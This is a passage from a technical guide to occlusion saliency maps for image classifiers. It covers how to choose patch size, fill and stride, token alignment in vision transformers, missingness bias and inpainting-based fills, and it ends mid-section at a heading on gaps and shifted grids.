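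The deletion score varied less with patch size than the localisation error did. For the standard networks, it varied by 7 to 8% of its mean between patches of 52 and 54 pixels, and by about 40% between patches of 5 and 53 pixels.

Robust training reduced the effect of a one-pixel change but did little against large ones. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these networks learned to ignore noise in single pixels but not the loss of a whole region. Even the largest patch, at 53 pixels, was too small for some images. It still gave an almost blank map for a photograph of a white fence that fills much of the frame. Bansal and colleagues chose this photograph as one of the images whose maps varied most, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

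### Sizes chosen by eye

Researchers chose many published patch sizes by looking at a few maps. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues made occlusion maps to compare with their own method. For the class "tiger cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog, they tried patches of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels and preferred 35, which they called "a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance". Zintgraf and colleagues used the same words that year to describe a patch of 10 pixels.

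Both groups may have been right about how their maps looked. Zintgraf and colleagues averaged the drops over all patches covering a pixel, so a 10-pixel patch could make an object look up to 18 pixels wider. Selvaraju and colleagues recorded one drop per position, so their 35-pixel patch could make it look up to 34 pixels wider. The two groups also filled the patch differently and tracked different scores. But a sharp, smooth map can still mark the wrong region or exaggerate the right one.

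### Large images and medical images

With a fixed budget of forward passes, the patch must grow with the image. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) measured the effect on images up to 8,192 pixels wide. In their artificial scenes, a network had to detect a checkerboard of 16 to 256 pixels among squares with other patterns. They also used 100 crops from microscope slides of lymph nodes, in which experts had outlined the tumours. They limited occlusion to about as many passes as their own method, a few hundred per image, and used patches that did not overlap. The score is the share of images in which the map's highest pixel lies inside the target. The patch sizes in the table are approximate, calculated from the number of passes.

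| Image width | Patch size, artificial scenes | Score | Patch size, tissue crops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40 | 0.47 | 30 | 0.55 |
| 1,024 | 75 | 0.27 | 55 | 0.48 |
| 2,048 | 140 | 0.24 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 4,096 | 275 | 0.12 | 185 | 0.33 |
| 8,192 | 590 | 0.01 | 350 | 0.29 |

The image grows along with the patch in this experiment, so the patch may not account for the whole decline, but its effect in the artificial scenes can be calculated. All pixels under one patch get the same value, and Danese and colleagues chose among tied pixels at random. A map that correctly picks out the 590-pixel-wide patch containing a 64-pixel-wide checkerboard therefore scores a hit only about 1% of the time.

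In medical images, the size of the evidence varies from one finding to the next. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that cuts a 512-pixel image into squares and evaluates each one separately. This technique differs from occlusion, but it shows how much of the image a network needs at once. With 64-pixel squares, the classifier ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above one without it 81.5% of the time, and with 256-pixel squares this rose to 90.6%. For tubes, pacemakers and other support devices, the figure stayed between 96.6% and 97.1% at every size tested. An occlusion patch that works for a pacemaker wire may therefore be too small for pneumonia.

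*Mammo-AGE*, a study that estimates the age of breast tissue from mammograms, uses patches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels because calcifications, lymph nodes and fatty tissue differ so much in size. It merges the results into one map. Other medical studies use a single small patch. In three-dimensional scans, the patch is a cube measured in voxels, the 3D counterpart of pixels. The cube is 5 voxels wide in *Predicting 2-year time to progression in diffuse large B cell lymphoma* and 3 voxels wide in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*.

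If only one patch size is used, a weak map can have several explanations. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* reports maps made with a 28-pixel gray patch for seven kinds of skin lesion. The largest drop was about 0.6 for vascular lesions but only 0.015 for dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. The study attributes the low value to the subtle appearance of these growths, but the patch may equally have been too small to hide enough of the lesion. Maps at 56 and 84 pixels would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

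### Tokens in a vision transformer

Bansal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, the patch's position relative to the tokens matters as well as its size. If the tokens are 16 pixels wide, a 16-pixel patch aligned with the token grid covers one whole token and no others. The same patch covers parts of two tokens if it is misaligned in one direction, and parts of four if it is misaligned in both.

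Patches rarely align exactly with tokens unless the user plans for it. On a 224-pixel image at stride 3, a 16-pixel patch has 70 positions along each side, and only 5 of them start at a token boundary. As a result, only 25 of the 4,900 cells in the map show the effect of removing one whole token.

A 29-pixel patch spans two tokens along a side if it starts within the first four pixels of a token, and three otherwise. It therefore overlaps four, six or nine tokens in total, and nine at a little over half of all positions. It completely hides at most one token, and at some positions none.

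| Patch size | Position | Tokens touched | Tokens hidden completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Aligned | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | Out of line in both directions | 4 | 0 |
| 29 | Any | 4, 6 or 9 | 0 or 1 |
| 32 | Aligned | 4 | 4 |
| 32 | Out of line in both directions | 9 | 1 |

A partly covered token is an unusual input because the network turns all 256 of its pixels into one vector, which must represent a piece of photograph, a piece of fill and the sharp edge between them. Two neighbouring cells of the map can then differ because the patch cut through more tokens in one position than in the other, even if it hid equally important content. Aligned patches avoid this. Danese and colleagues also align their masks for a slide classifier that processes each slide in 224-pixel tiles, so each mask either replaces a tile entirely or leaves it untouched.

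The occlusion patch should align with the tokens of the image that the network receives. Most vision-language models resize, pad or crop an image before cutting it into tokens, as *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes, so it is safer to apply the patch after these steps.

The token size also needs checking, since not every model uses the familiar 16 pixels. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) compares medical classifiers with tokens 2 to 28 pixels wide (the "patch" of its title is the token) and finds that the smallest worked best overall. If tokens are t pixels wide, an occlusion patch p pixels wide touches between ⌈p/t⌉ and ⌈(p − 1)/t⌉ + 1 of them along each side, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 16-pixel patch touches 8 or 9 2-pixel tokens per side, so alignment hardly matters, but it can never hide a whole 28-pixel token. A patch must be at least 2t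 − 1 pixels wide to hide a complete token wherever it lands, which is 31 pixels for 16-pixel tokens and 55 for 28-pixel ones.

### A way to choose

The best starting point is the expected size of the feature the classifier relies on, measured in pixels of the resized image. If a mole is about 22 pixels wide, patches of 11, 22 and 44 pixels cover half, one and two times its width. For a vision transformer with 16-pixel tokens, patches of 16, 32 and 48 pixels aligned to the token grid cover a similar range. If nobody knows what the classifier uses, a wider range is needed, perhaps 8 to 128 pixels. Choosing the sizes before looking at any map removes the temptation to keep the size whose map best matches expectations.

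Maps made with different patch sizes are easiest to compare if the stride, fill, target score and colour scale stay the same. Larger patches usually cause larger drops in the target score, as Bansal and colleagues observed, so giving each map its own colour scale would hide one of the main differences between them.

Comparing a marked region across patch sizes also helps characterise the evidence. If each score drop is plotted at the patch centre, the object's width can be estimated by subtracting p − 1 from the region's width, where p is the patch size. A region 47 pixels wide at a patch size of 29 and 71 pixels wide at 53 gives an estimate of 19 both times, as expected for a compact object. The estimate is too low if the patch has to hide much of the object before the score falls. An estimate close to 1 means that the region is about as wide as the patch, so the map shows the object's position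 but not its size. A region that appears only with larger patches suggests that the evidence is large or consists of several pieces that can substitute for one another.

A published map should come with its patch size in pixels, the size of the classifier's input, and the maps made at other patch sizes, including the blank ones. A patch size given as a percentage can be ambiguous. *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks* (Badawi, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) describes a "20%" square mask with a stride of 22 pixels on mammograms of 224 by 224 pixels. The patch is 45 pixels wide if the 20% refers to the width, and 100 pixels wide if it refers to the area. The stride matches MATLAB's default of 10% of the input size, which makes 45 pixels more likely, but a reader who wants to repeat the maps can't be sure.

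## Choosing what fills the patch

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so the only way to hide a region is to put something else there. Each drop on an occlusion map therefore combines two effects: the loss of what the patch covered and the influence of what replaced it. If f₀ is the score the classifier would give if it could ignore the region altogether, the drop is

f(x) − f(x̄) = [f(x) − f₀] + [f₀ − f(x̄)].

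The first bracket is the evidence lost, and the second is the effect of the fill. The map shows only their sum, because an ordinary convolutional network can't run on an image with missing pixels. Suppose f(x) is 0.90 and f₀ is 0.70, so the evidence lost is 0.20 whatever the fill. A gray patch that lowers the score to 0.55 gives a drop of 0.35, of which 0.15 comes from the gray. A fill that affects the score less might leave it at 0.68, for a drop of 0.22, of which only 0.02 comes from the fill.

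In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) covered irregular areas of photographs of 196 kinds of car with plain gray or with cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble. With the same share of the image covered, a classifier that had never trained on covered cars lost more accuracy with foliage and rubble than with gray. A possible explanation comes from gradient-based heatmaps, which stayed on the visible parts of the car under gray but often moved to the covering itself under foliage or rubble of exactly the same shape.

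The gray fill itself also affects the prediction, though. In Agarwal and Nguyen's photograph of a freight car, a gray patch over part of the car more than halved the probability. Graying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The background is unlikely to matter more than the car, so the gray itself probably caused most of that drop.

### Plain colours and the meaning of zero

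A patch filled with zeros is black if it is filled before normalisation and gray if it is filled afterwards. For most ImageNet classifiers, normalisation subtracts the mean colour, (0.485, 0.456, 0.406) for red, green and blue, and divides by the standard deviations, (0.229, 0.224, 0.225). The classifier therefore receives a red value of (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.12 for a black pixel and 0 for a gray one.

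| Colour before normalisation | Red after | Green after | Blue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −2.12 | −2.04 | −1.80 |
| ImageNet mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle gray (0.5) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| White (1) | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.64 |

To get a black patch after normalisation, a user has to enter the three values in the first row. The opposite mistake, applying a fill of 0.5 after normalisation, is less visible. It produces a light, slightly reddish gray, equivalent to (0.60, 0.57, 0.52) in the original image. The fill values also depend on the model's normalisation constants. For a network that normalises with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, black is −1.

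The same confusion of scales can turn one fill into another. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* describes a sliding window that adds weak noise (standard deviation 0.05) to normalised pixels and then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. That range suits ordinary pixels, but normalised values below 0 are just darker than average, and clipping raises them all to the mean colour. With ImageNet's constants, it would also lower every red value above 0.71 on the original scale to 0.71. Because the noise is so weak, most of the change comes from the clipping, and the window acts as a partial mean-colour fill, as the paper acknowledges.

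A plain colour can also fail to hide anything. If the pixels under the patch already have the colour of the fill, the covered image is identical to the original and the score drop is zero, even if the classifier relies on those pixels. A black patch on a black sheep removes little more than the shading of the wool, and a grey patch on a grey road has the same problem. In a chest X-ray, where air-filled lung is dark and bone is bright, a black patch changes a rib far more than the lung beside it.

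Where the colours do differ, the patch adds a flat area with four straight edges, and the contrast at those edges changes from one position to the next. A gray patch on snow has different edges from a gray patch on asphalt, so the score drops can differ even if the classifier ignores both surfaces. A constant effect would be less harmful to the map. If the fill lowered the score by 0.05 everywhere, every cell would shift by the same amount and the pattern would survive. Filling with the mean colour limits the problem but does not remove it. The mean is never more than 0.6 away from any pixel value, while black can be 1.0 away. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) says that in microscope images of tissue, black or single-colour patches create patterns that do not look like tissue and distort the map.

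### Noise and blur

Filling the patch with random pixels was an early attempt to avoid the flat square. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used this method to measure how much of an image a single unit in a network responds to. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and moved a patch of random pixels, 11 pixels wide, across each one at a stride of 3, which produced about 5,000 covered copies per image. They recorded how much the unit's activity changed at each position, aligned the resulting maps on the point of strongest activity and averaged them. In the last pooling layer of a network trained to recognise places, units responded to a region about 72 pixels wide, although the architecture would allow 195.

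Grün and colleagues later argued for random pixels because convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges. A square of one colour may therefore affect the output unpredictably, while random values are less likely to form a feature the network recognises. In experiments with their own software, they also found that the colour of a plain square affects how important the covered features seem. Zhou and colleagues' experiment tracked internal units rather than class scores, and it does not test whether noise is better.

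"Noise" can mean very different fills. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) draws random values around 0 with a spread of 20, on a scale where white is 255, and clips the negative ones to 0. If the spread is the standard deviation, the average brightness is about 8, so the patch is nearly black with a faint speckle. The paper also offers a blurred version, which it describes as smooth and plausible in a photograph, but a blur with a radius of 20 pixels averages the speckle away and leaves an almost uniform near-black patch. Patches of random colours over the full range look very different from both.

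A blur fill replaces the patch with the same region from a blurred copy of the whole image. This removes fine detail without creating a sharp colour contrast at the border, but the region keeps its average colour and some of its coarse shape, and near the border it also picks up colour from outside the patch. Much of the evidence for a class can survive. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire images with a radius of 10 pixels, the classifier's confidence in the target class still averaged 0.32. A small drop in confidence after blurring a patch may therefore only mean that the blur was too weak.

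A blur's strength depends on the width of the filter as well as the stated radius. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, also used a radius of 10, but their filter was only 21 pixels wide, which cuts the bell curve off 10 pixels from its centre. This makes the blur about as strong as one with a radius of 5.6 and no cutoff. They could still roughly tell by eye what a photograph showed when all of it was blurred.

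| Fill | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | Colour, texture and shape | A flat area with edges; no change where the image already has that colour |
| Mean colour | Colour, texture and shape | The same, usually with less contrast |
| Random pixels | Colour, texture and shape | Speckle that ordinary photographs lack |
| Blur | Fine detail | The average colour and coarse shapes |
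| Opposite hue | The original colours | Brightness, texture and shape, in unnatural colours |
| Generated content | The particular content of the region | New content, possibly the same object again |

Every fill in the table has side effects, so two recent papers use several. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) rejects black, noise and pasted backgrounds because they can distort the meaning of the image. It reports that blur, mean colour or a low-detail version alone weakens a region too much or too little, so it mixes the three with adjustable weights. Tokas and colleagues choose one of seven fills for each image. They hide a concept, such as a smile, with each fill in turn, and a second network, which links images with text, turns the original and covered versions into vectors. They keep the fill that shifts the image's vector in the direction closest to that of the word for the concept.

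That procedure suits a single question about a single object. In an occlusion map, a fill that changed from cell to cell would make the cells impossible to compare, because each cell's value would include the effect of a different fill. The second network's output also shows only whether that network still detects the smile, and the classifier under test may respond differently.

### Which fill hides a bird best?

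Agarwal and Nguyen tested four fills on whole objects. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs of birds, traced each bird with a segmentation network, and filled the outline with blur, gray, noise or content from an inpainter, a generative network that completes missing parts of an image. They then ran the Inception-v3 classifier on the filled images and used MS-SSIM, which applies SSIM at several scales, to measure how closely each one resembled its original.

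| Fill | Birds still classified correctly | MS-SSIM with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Gray | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Inpainted | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

The result for blur fits the earlier finding that much of the evidence survives blurring. Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that an inpainter removes the evidence better than blur or gray does. They describe blurred and grayed-out birds as three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, which is right for blur, but the factor for gray is 1.5.

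Low accuracy doesn't by itself show that a fill is good, because a classifier can miss a bird either because the bird is gone or because the fill looks like something else. A fill that made the classifier label every photograph a jigsaw puzzle would score 0% and be useless for an occlusion map. The ideal fill would leave exactly the accuracy that the background alone supports. That figure is unknown and need not be close to zero, since open water makes a duck more likely than an ostrich. Noise gave the lowest accuracy of the four fills, 4.4%, but this may be below the ideal figure, which would mean that the noise itself misleads the classifier. The 8.9% for inpainting may be above it if the inpainter sometimes drew another bird.

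Gray, blur and noise all left a bird-shaped area in the picture, as Agarwal and Nguyen point out, so the classifier could have recognised some birds by their silhouettes. A sliding square does not trace the object's outline, so the ranking may be different for an ordinary occlusion map. A more direct test would put the patch where there is nothing to remove and measure how much the score still changes.

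### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues coined the term "missingness bias" for the effect of a fill that pushes predictions systematically in one direction. They blacked out increasing numbers of 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. With half of each image black, the network predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, among them "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original class.

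Agarwal and Nguyen had seen the same thing three years earlier with gray fill. They made 100,000 images by graying out random sets of irregular regions in 200 photographs, and the classifier assigned about a fifth of the images to three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. When an inpainter filled the regions instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

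The colour does not seem to cause the bias. Jain and colleagues repeated the test with the mean colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel, and got results much like those for black. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it, and part of the reduction may be due to the evidence that blur leaves in the image.

The choice of colour still affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours. LIME hides random sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the scores. For the ResNet-50, the regions LIME ranked highest under one colour agreed with those under another hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

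They tried two remedies. The first was to retrain the network on images with half the squares blacked out. This reduced the bias considerably, but it produces a different network, whose map need not describe the original. The second works only for vision transformers. After the network has cut the image into tokens and added their positions, the program deletes the tokens under the patch and passes the rest on. Self-attention accepts any number of tokens, so no fill is necessary and the second bracket in the equation above largely disappears. As more of the image was removed, Jain and colleagues' transformer kept its original predictions much longer this way than the ResNet-50 did, and retraining it with missing tokens made little difference. Blacking out pixels also disrupted the transformer's predictions less than the ResNet-50's, but dropping tokens worked better.

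Dropping tokens requires access to the model's internals, and it removes exactly the chosen area only if the patch lines up with the token grid. Jain and colleagues delete every token that the patch touches. If a 29-by-29-pixel patch touches nine 16-by-16-pixel tokens, this would remove a 48-by-48-pixel square, nearly three times the area the user chose.

### Measuring and correcting the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the same problem in medicine. In their example, a vision transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but its answer changes to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. Over many scans, the answers shifted towards "healthy" even when Sridhar and colleagues did not black out the central squares, which were the most likely to contain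 the tumour.

To measure the shift, they count how often the classifier chooses each class on complete images and on blanked ones. If p_c is the share of complete images assigned to class c and q_c is the share of blanked images, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D = Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

where the sum runs over all classes. The value is 0 if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. Take four classes, three kinds of tumour and "healthy", each with a share of 25% on complete scans. If blanking raises "healthy" to 70% and leaves 10% for each tumour, D = 0.7 × ln 2.8 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.4 = 0.45. The measure detects only a shift in the totals. If blanking turned as many healthy scans into tumours as tumours into healthy scans, D would still be 0.

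Sridhar and colleagues' correction, called MCal, leaves the classifier as it is and adjusts its logits. If z is the list of logits for a blanked image, the corrected list is

Wz + b,

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants, one per class. A program fits both on pairs of complete and blanked images, so that the corrected answer on the blanked image matches the original answer on the complete one. With four classes this takes only 20 numbers, and fitting them took at most 5 seconds. The fitting problem is convex, which means that it has no false optima in which the program could get stuck. The bias depends on how much of the image is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level.

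They compared the method with alternatives on eight medical datasets, three of them image datasets. Retraining on blanked images gave the lowest bias on brain scans, 0.00067, but the linear correction often did better elsewhere. Using a single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining. Replacing black with the mean colour gave inconsistent results. In the tests they show, the correction also raised the classifier's accuracy on blanked inputs. The correction needs the logits, which some web services don't provide. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, so they can overfit unless the user simplifies W.

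The correction learns to reproduce the answer for the complete image, even when the black squares hide the tumour. It may therefore restore scores that fell because the evidence was hidden, shrinking the drops that an occlusion map is meant to show.

### From many squares to a single patch

All these experiments blank far more of the image at once than an occlusion map does. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 98 squares of 16 by 16 pixels cover half the area, while a 29-pixel square patch covers 1.7% and a 53-pixel one 5.6%. The smallest step in Sridhar and colleagues' tests blanks one-sixteenth of the image, the same area as a 56-pixel square patch, and the largest blanks fifteen-sixteenths.

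A single patch also disturbs a photograph differently from dozens of scattered black squares, which together look like a crossword. Jain and colleagues found a weaker bias with very large squares, which cover the same area with fewer edges and no fine grid. This suggests that the pattern causes much of the bias, and that a single patch should cause less.

A gray patch can change the classifier's output even when it covers only background. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a gray 53-pixel patch over 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and found that, at positions outside the object's bounding box, the probability of the correct class changed by 0.09 on average. Some of this change may reflect real use of the background, but an occlusion map does not separate that from the effect of the patch itself. An uncertainty of 0.09 hardly matters for a drop of 0.6 over the object, but a similar background level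 would be six times the largest drop that the skin lesion study reported for dermatofibroma, which was 0.015. That study used another classifier and a smaller patch, so the 0.09 figure does not transfer directly. Anyone interpreting such a small drop needs the equivalent figure for their own model.

The KL measure would also work for a single patch. A user could put one patch at a random place in each of a few thousand images, count how often the classifier predicts each class, and compare those counts with the counts for the complete images.

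### Sampling a replacement from the surroundings

Another approach is to fill the patch with something that could plausibly have been there. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, start from the idea that the covered pixels are unknown. The right score for an image with unknown pixels is then an average over everything they might be, with likely contents counting more:

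p(c | rest) = Σ p(w | rest) · p(c | rest, w),

where w is a possible content of the patch and the sum runs over all of them. No computer can add up every possible content, so they estimate the average from 10 samples. Their method, prediction difference analysis, works as follows.

1. Choose a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a window of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Look at the border of the window, 2 pixels wide, which stays visible.
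3. Draw a random content for the patch that fits this border, using a statistical model of small image windows.
4. Put it into the image, run the classifier, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 10 scores.
5. Average the 10 probabilities and compare the result with the original probability on the log-odds scale.
6. Move the patch by one pixel and start again. At the end, give each pixel the average over all the patches that covered it.

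The statistical model is a multivariate normal distribution, which describes each pixel by its mean and its correlations with the others. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. If the visible pixel is 0.9, the hidden one has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.06. A value sampled from this distribution continues the bright area, whereas a gray patch would set the hidden pixel to 0.5 and create an edge.

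Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional sampling with a simpler version that ignores the patch's surroundings and copies content from the same place in other photographs. In their examples, an ostrich and a saxophone, they judged by eye that the maps from conditional sampling were more concentrated on the object. The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

Filling the patch with samples from a model that predicts its content from the surrounding pixels changes what the map measures. A region now stands out only if the classifier uses it and its content is hard to predict from its surroundings. For example, a classifier may recognise aeroplanes partly by blue sky. The fill model can predict a small piece of sky almost perfectly from the pixels around it, so every sample is more sky and the classifier's score barely drops. The map would be blank over the sky,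 although the classifier depends on it.

### Calling an inpainter at every position

An inpainter does the same job with a far better model of images. Agarwal and Nguyen added one to the sliding-patch method and called the result SP-G. At each position, the program gives the inpainter the photograph and a mask marking the patch. The inpainter returns a complete image, and the program uses only the pixels inside the patch as the fill. The rest of the method is unchanged, including the patch size of 29 and the stride of 3, so each map needs 4,356 calls to the inpainter. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill-v1, trained on the same photographs as the classifier, and filled each position once, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues average over 10 fillings.

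In a photograph of a nail, a gray 53-pixel patch began to lower the probability of "nail" while it was still well away from the nail. The probability approached zero when the patch covered most of the nail, and the map showed a large blob. With the inpainter, the probability stayed fairly steady until the patch reached the nail, and the marked area fitted the object much better. Over the 1,000 photographs mentioned above, the average change outside the object's box was 0.04 with the inpainter and 0.09 with gray.

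Part of the 0.05 difference could be real evidence that SP-G does not detect, rather than an effect of the gray, because the inpainter also restores the background it covers. If a classifier uses the grass around a cow, a gray patch on the grass removes a little evidence, while an inpainted patch puts it back.

SP-G's maps also changed less with patch size. Agarwal and Nguyen made maps of 1,000 images at five patch sizes from 5 to 53 pixels and compared every pair of sizes. SP-G was more consistent than gray by SSIM and by a measure based on edge directions. The two were about equal by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pixels, not the size of the drops. SSIM tends to be high for faint maps, and inpainting makes drops smaller, so some of SP-G's advantage in SSIM may not reflect greater consistency. SP-G also scored better than gray on localisation and deletion.

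### Where inpainters go wrong

A good inpainter can restore what the patch was supposed to hide. When the patch covered part of the freight car, DeepFill-v1 completed the car. This is the normal outcome when the patch is smaller than the object, since the inpainter can reconstruct the hidden part from the visible parts. The score then barely changes, and the map can be blank in the middle of a large object that the classifier uses. Inpainting therefore makes patch size more important in one respect, because the patch must hide enough of the object that the inpainter can't reconstruct it.

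An inpainter can redraw a masked object from just a few leftover pixels. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tested LaMa, a newer inpainter designed for large gaps, with LIME. In one photograph they masked three rose hips, but the mask missed a thin rim of each fruit, and LaMa redrew all three. When they widened the mask by 8 pixels, LaMa filled the area with background and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. A sliding patch leaves such remnants in most positions, because it hides an object completely only when the object lies entirely inside it.

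Older inpainters may not even produce realistic images. Lindl and colleagues compared 50,000 altered images with 10,000 real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the features a network extracts from the two sets differ, so lower is better.

| Fill in LIME | Distance from real images | Agreement between repeated runs (1 = complete) | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
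| Mean colour of each region | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 s |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | 0.723 | 8.7 s |
| LaMa | 6.7 | 0.852 | 12.1 s |

By this measure, images filled by DeepFill were further from real photographs than images filled with plain colours. LaMa's were much closer, though a low distance does not prove that the object has gone, since an inpainter that redraws the object would also score very well. Both inpainters also made LIME's results less stable from run to run than the plain colours did, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen had found LIME more stable with DeepFill than with gray. The two comparisons used different plain fills and different measures of agreement, which may explain the conflict. One likely reason for the instability is that what an inpainter draws in a region depends on which other regions are missing. This would not affect a single sliding patch, because no other region is missing.

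Lindl and colleagues also show a photograph of a band-aid for which LIME ranked the band-aid first when the inpainting model LaMa supplied the fill, but not with any of eight plain fills, including black and several kinds of mean and median colour. The example shows that trying more colours is not always enough, but it is one image that they picked because the default fill had failed. On 100 random images, explanations made with LaMa scored somewhat better than those made with the mean colour on a measure that crops the marked region and classifies it alone.

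Inpainting has become faster. In 2019, DeepFill-v1 took 0.2 seconds for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 15 minutes for a map of 4,356 positions. Based on Lindl and colleagues' times, LaMa takes less than 0.01 seconds per image on a 2020s data-centre GPU, or roughly half a minute for the same map.

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, produce more realistic content but take longer. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test in which Stable Diffusion fills a region using a text prompt that names the classifier's second choice of class. The test leaves out some of ImageNet's finer categories because the model cannot draw them. It also stops once half the image has been replaced, because beyond that the model often just adds another object. Both limits apply to a sliding patch. If the model cannot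 draw a rare bird, it will replace the bird's head with that of a more common species, and the drop in the classifier's score will then measure the difference between the two species.

In medicine and ecology, that kind of replacement can be the aim. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. A map made this way shows how the score would change if the tissue were healthy, which is close to what a doctor wants to know. A map made with gray patches shows how the score changes when a gray square covers the region, and prediction difference analysis shows how it changes when the region's content is unknown. A region can matter by one of these measures and not by another, so two maps that disagree may both be correct.

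### Comparing fills on the same image

Changing the fill leaves the evidence lost unchanged, so any difference between two maps made with the same patches comes from the fills. This makes a second and third fill the simplest check. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, and covering three regions produces these drops:

| Region | Black | White | Mean colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
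| Dark collar | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Grass | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The face matters to the classifier whichever fill replaces it. For the grass, even the sign of the drop depends on the fill, so these drops are no evidence that the classifier uses the grass. The collar result is ambiguous because black may have failed to hide the collar, or white may have added a bright square that disturbs the classifier. An inpainted patch large enough to cover the whole collar could help decide between these explanations, provided the user checks that the collar is gone from the filled image.

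For a first map of a convolutional network, the mean colour is a reasonable choice because it takes little compute, is repeatable and never contrasts extremely with the image. Making one map with black patches and another with white is a good second test, since no region can match both. For a vision transformer whose code is available, dropping aligned tokens avoids having to choose a colour. An inpainter is most useful where a plain patch would be unlike any input the classifier has received, as on tissue slides, and where the patch can cover the whole feature.

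A published map should come with the fill values, their scale and the point in preprocessing at which the program applied them. "Gray" could mean 127 on a scale of 255, the ImageNet mean of (124, 116, 104) or zero after normalisation, and "noise" is even less specific without its range. For blur, readers need the radius and the width of the filter. For an inpainter, they need the model, its training data and a few of the filled images.

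## Choosing the stride and estimating the computing cost

The stride sets the distance between neighbouring measurements in an occlusion map, so it determines how many cells the map has and how long it takes to compute. The patch size, rather than the stride, limits how small a feature the map can isolate, because each cell measures the effect of covering a whole patch.

### What a smaller stride adds

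Suppose a classifier relies on two single pixels in the same row, at positions 100 and 110, and that covering either one lowers the score by 0.3 and covering both lowers it by 0.6. A 29-pixel patch covers pixel 100 when its centre is anywhere from 86 to 114, and pixel 110 when its centre is from 96 to 124. At stride 1 the drop is therefore 0.3 for centres from 86 to 95, 0.6 from 96 to 114 and 0.3 from 115 to 124. The map shows a single region 39 pixels wide, with its highest part centred on pixel 105, which has no effect on the score. Because stride 1 is the smallest possible, changing the stride cannot separate the two pixels. Reducing the patch to 5 pixels does separate them, because the score then drops only for centres from 98 to 102 and from 108 to 112.

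A small stride helps locate the edges of a region. In this example, the response begins when the patch's right-hand column reaches pixel 100, so the edge of the response gives the position of the first pixel that matters. This position is exact at stride 1 but can be off by up to 15 pixels at stride 16.

A large stride can also miss the full effect of a feature that is smaller than the patch. If the score falls only when a patch hides the whole feature, at least one patch has to land over all of it. For a feature w pixels wide, p − w + 1 starting positions achieve this in each direction. Away from the image border, success is certain only if

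s ≤ p − w + 1.

For the 19-pixel tennis ball and a 29-pixel patch, the limit is 11. At stride 16, some patch hides the ball completely in only 47% of the ball's possible positions. In the rest, the map shows a weaker drop or none, even though the patch is much larger than the ball.

In current versions of MONAI, users set the overlap between neighbouring patches instead of the stride. At the default overlap of 25%, enlarging the patch from 16 to 64 pixels raises the stride from 12 to 48. Changing only the patch size therefore also changes how finely the map samples the image. Keeping a stride of 12 with the 64-pixel patch requires an overlap of 81%.

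### Gaps, invented detail and a shifted grid

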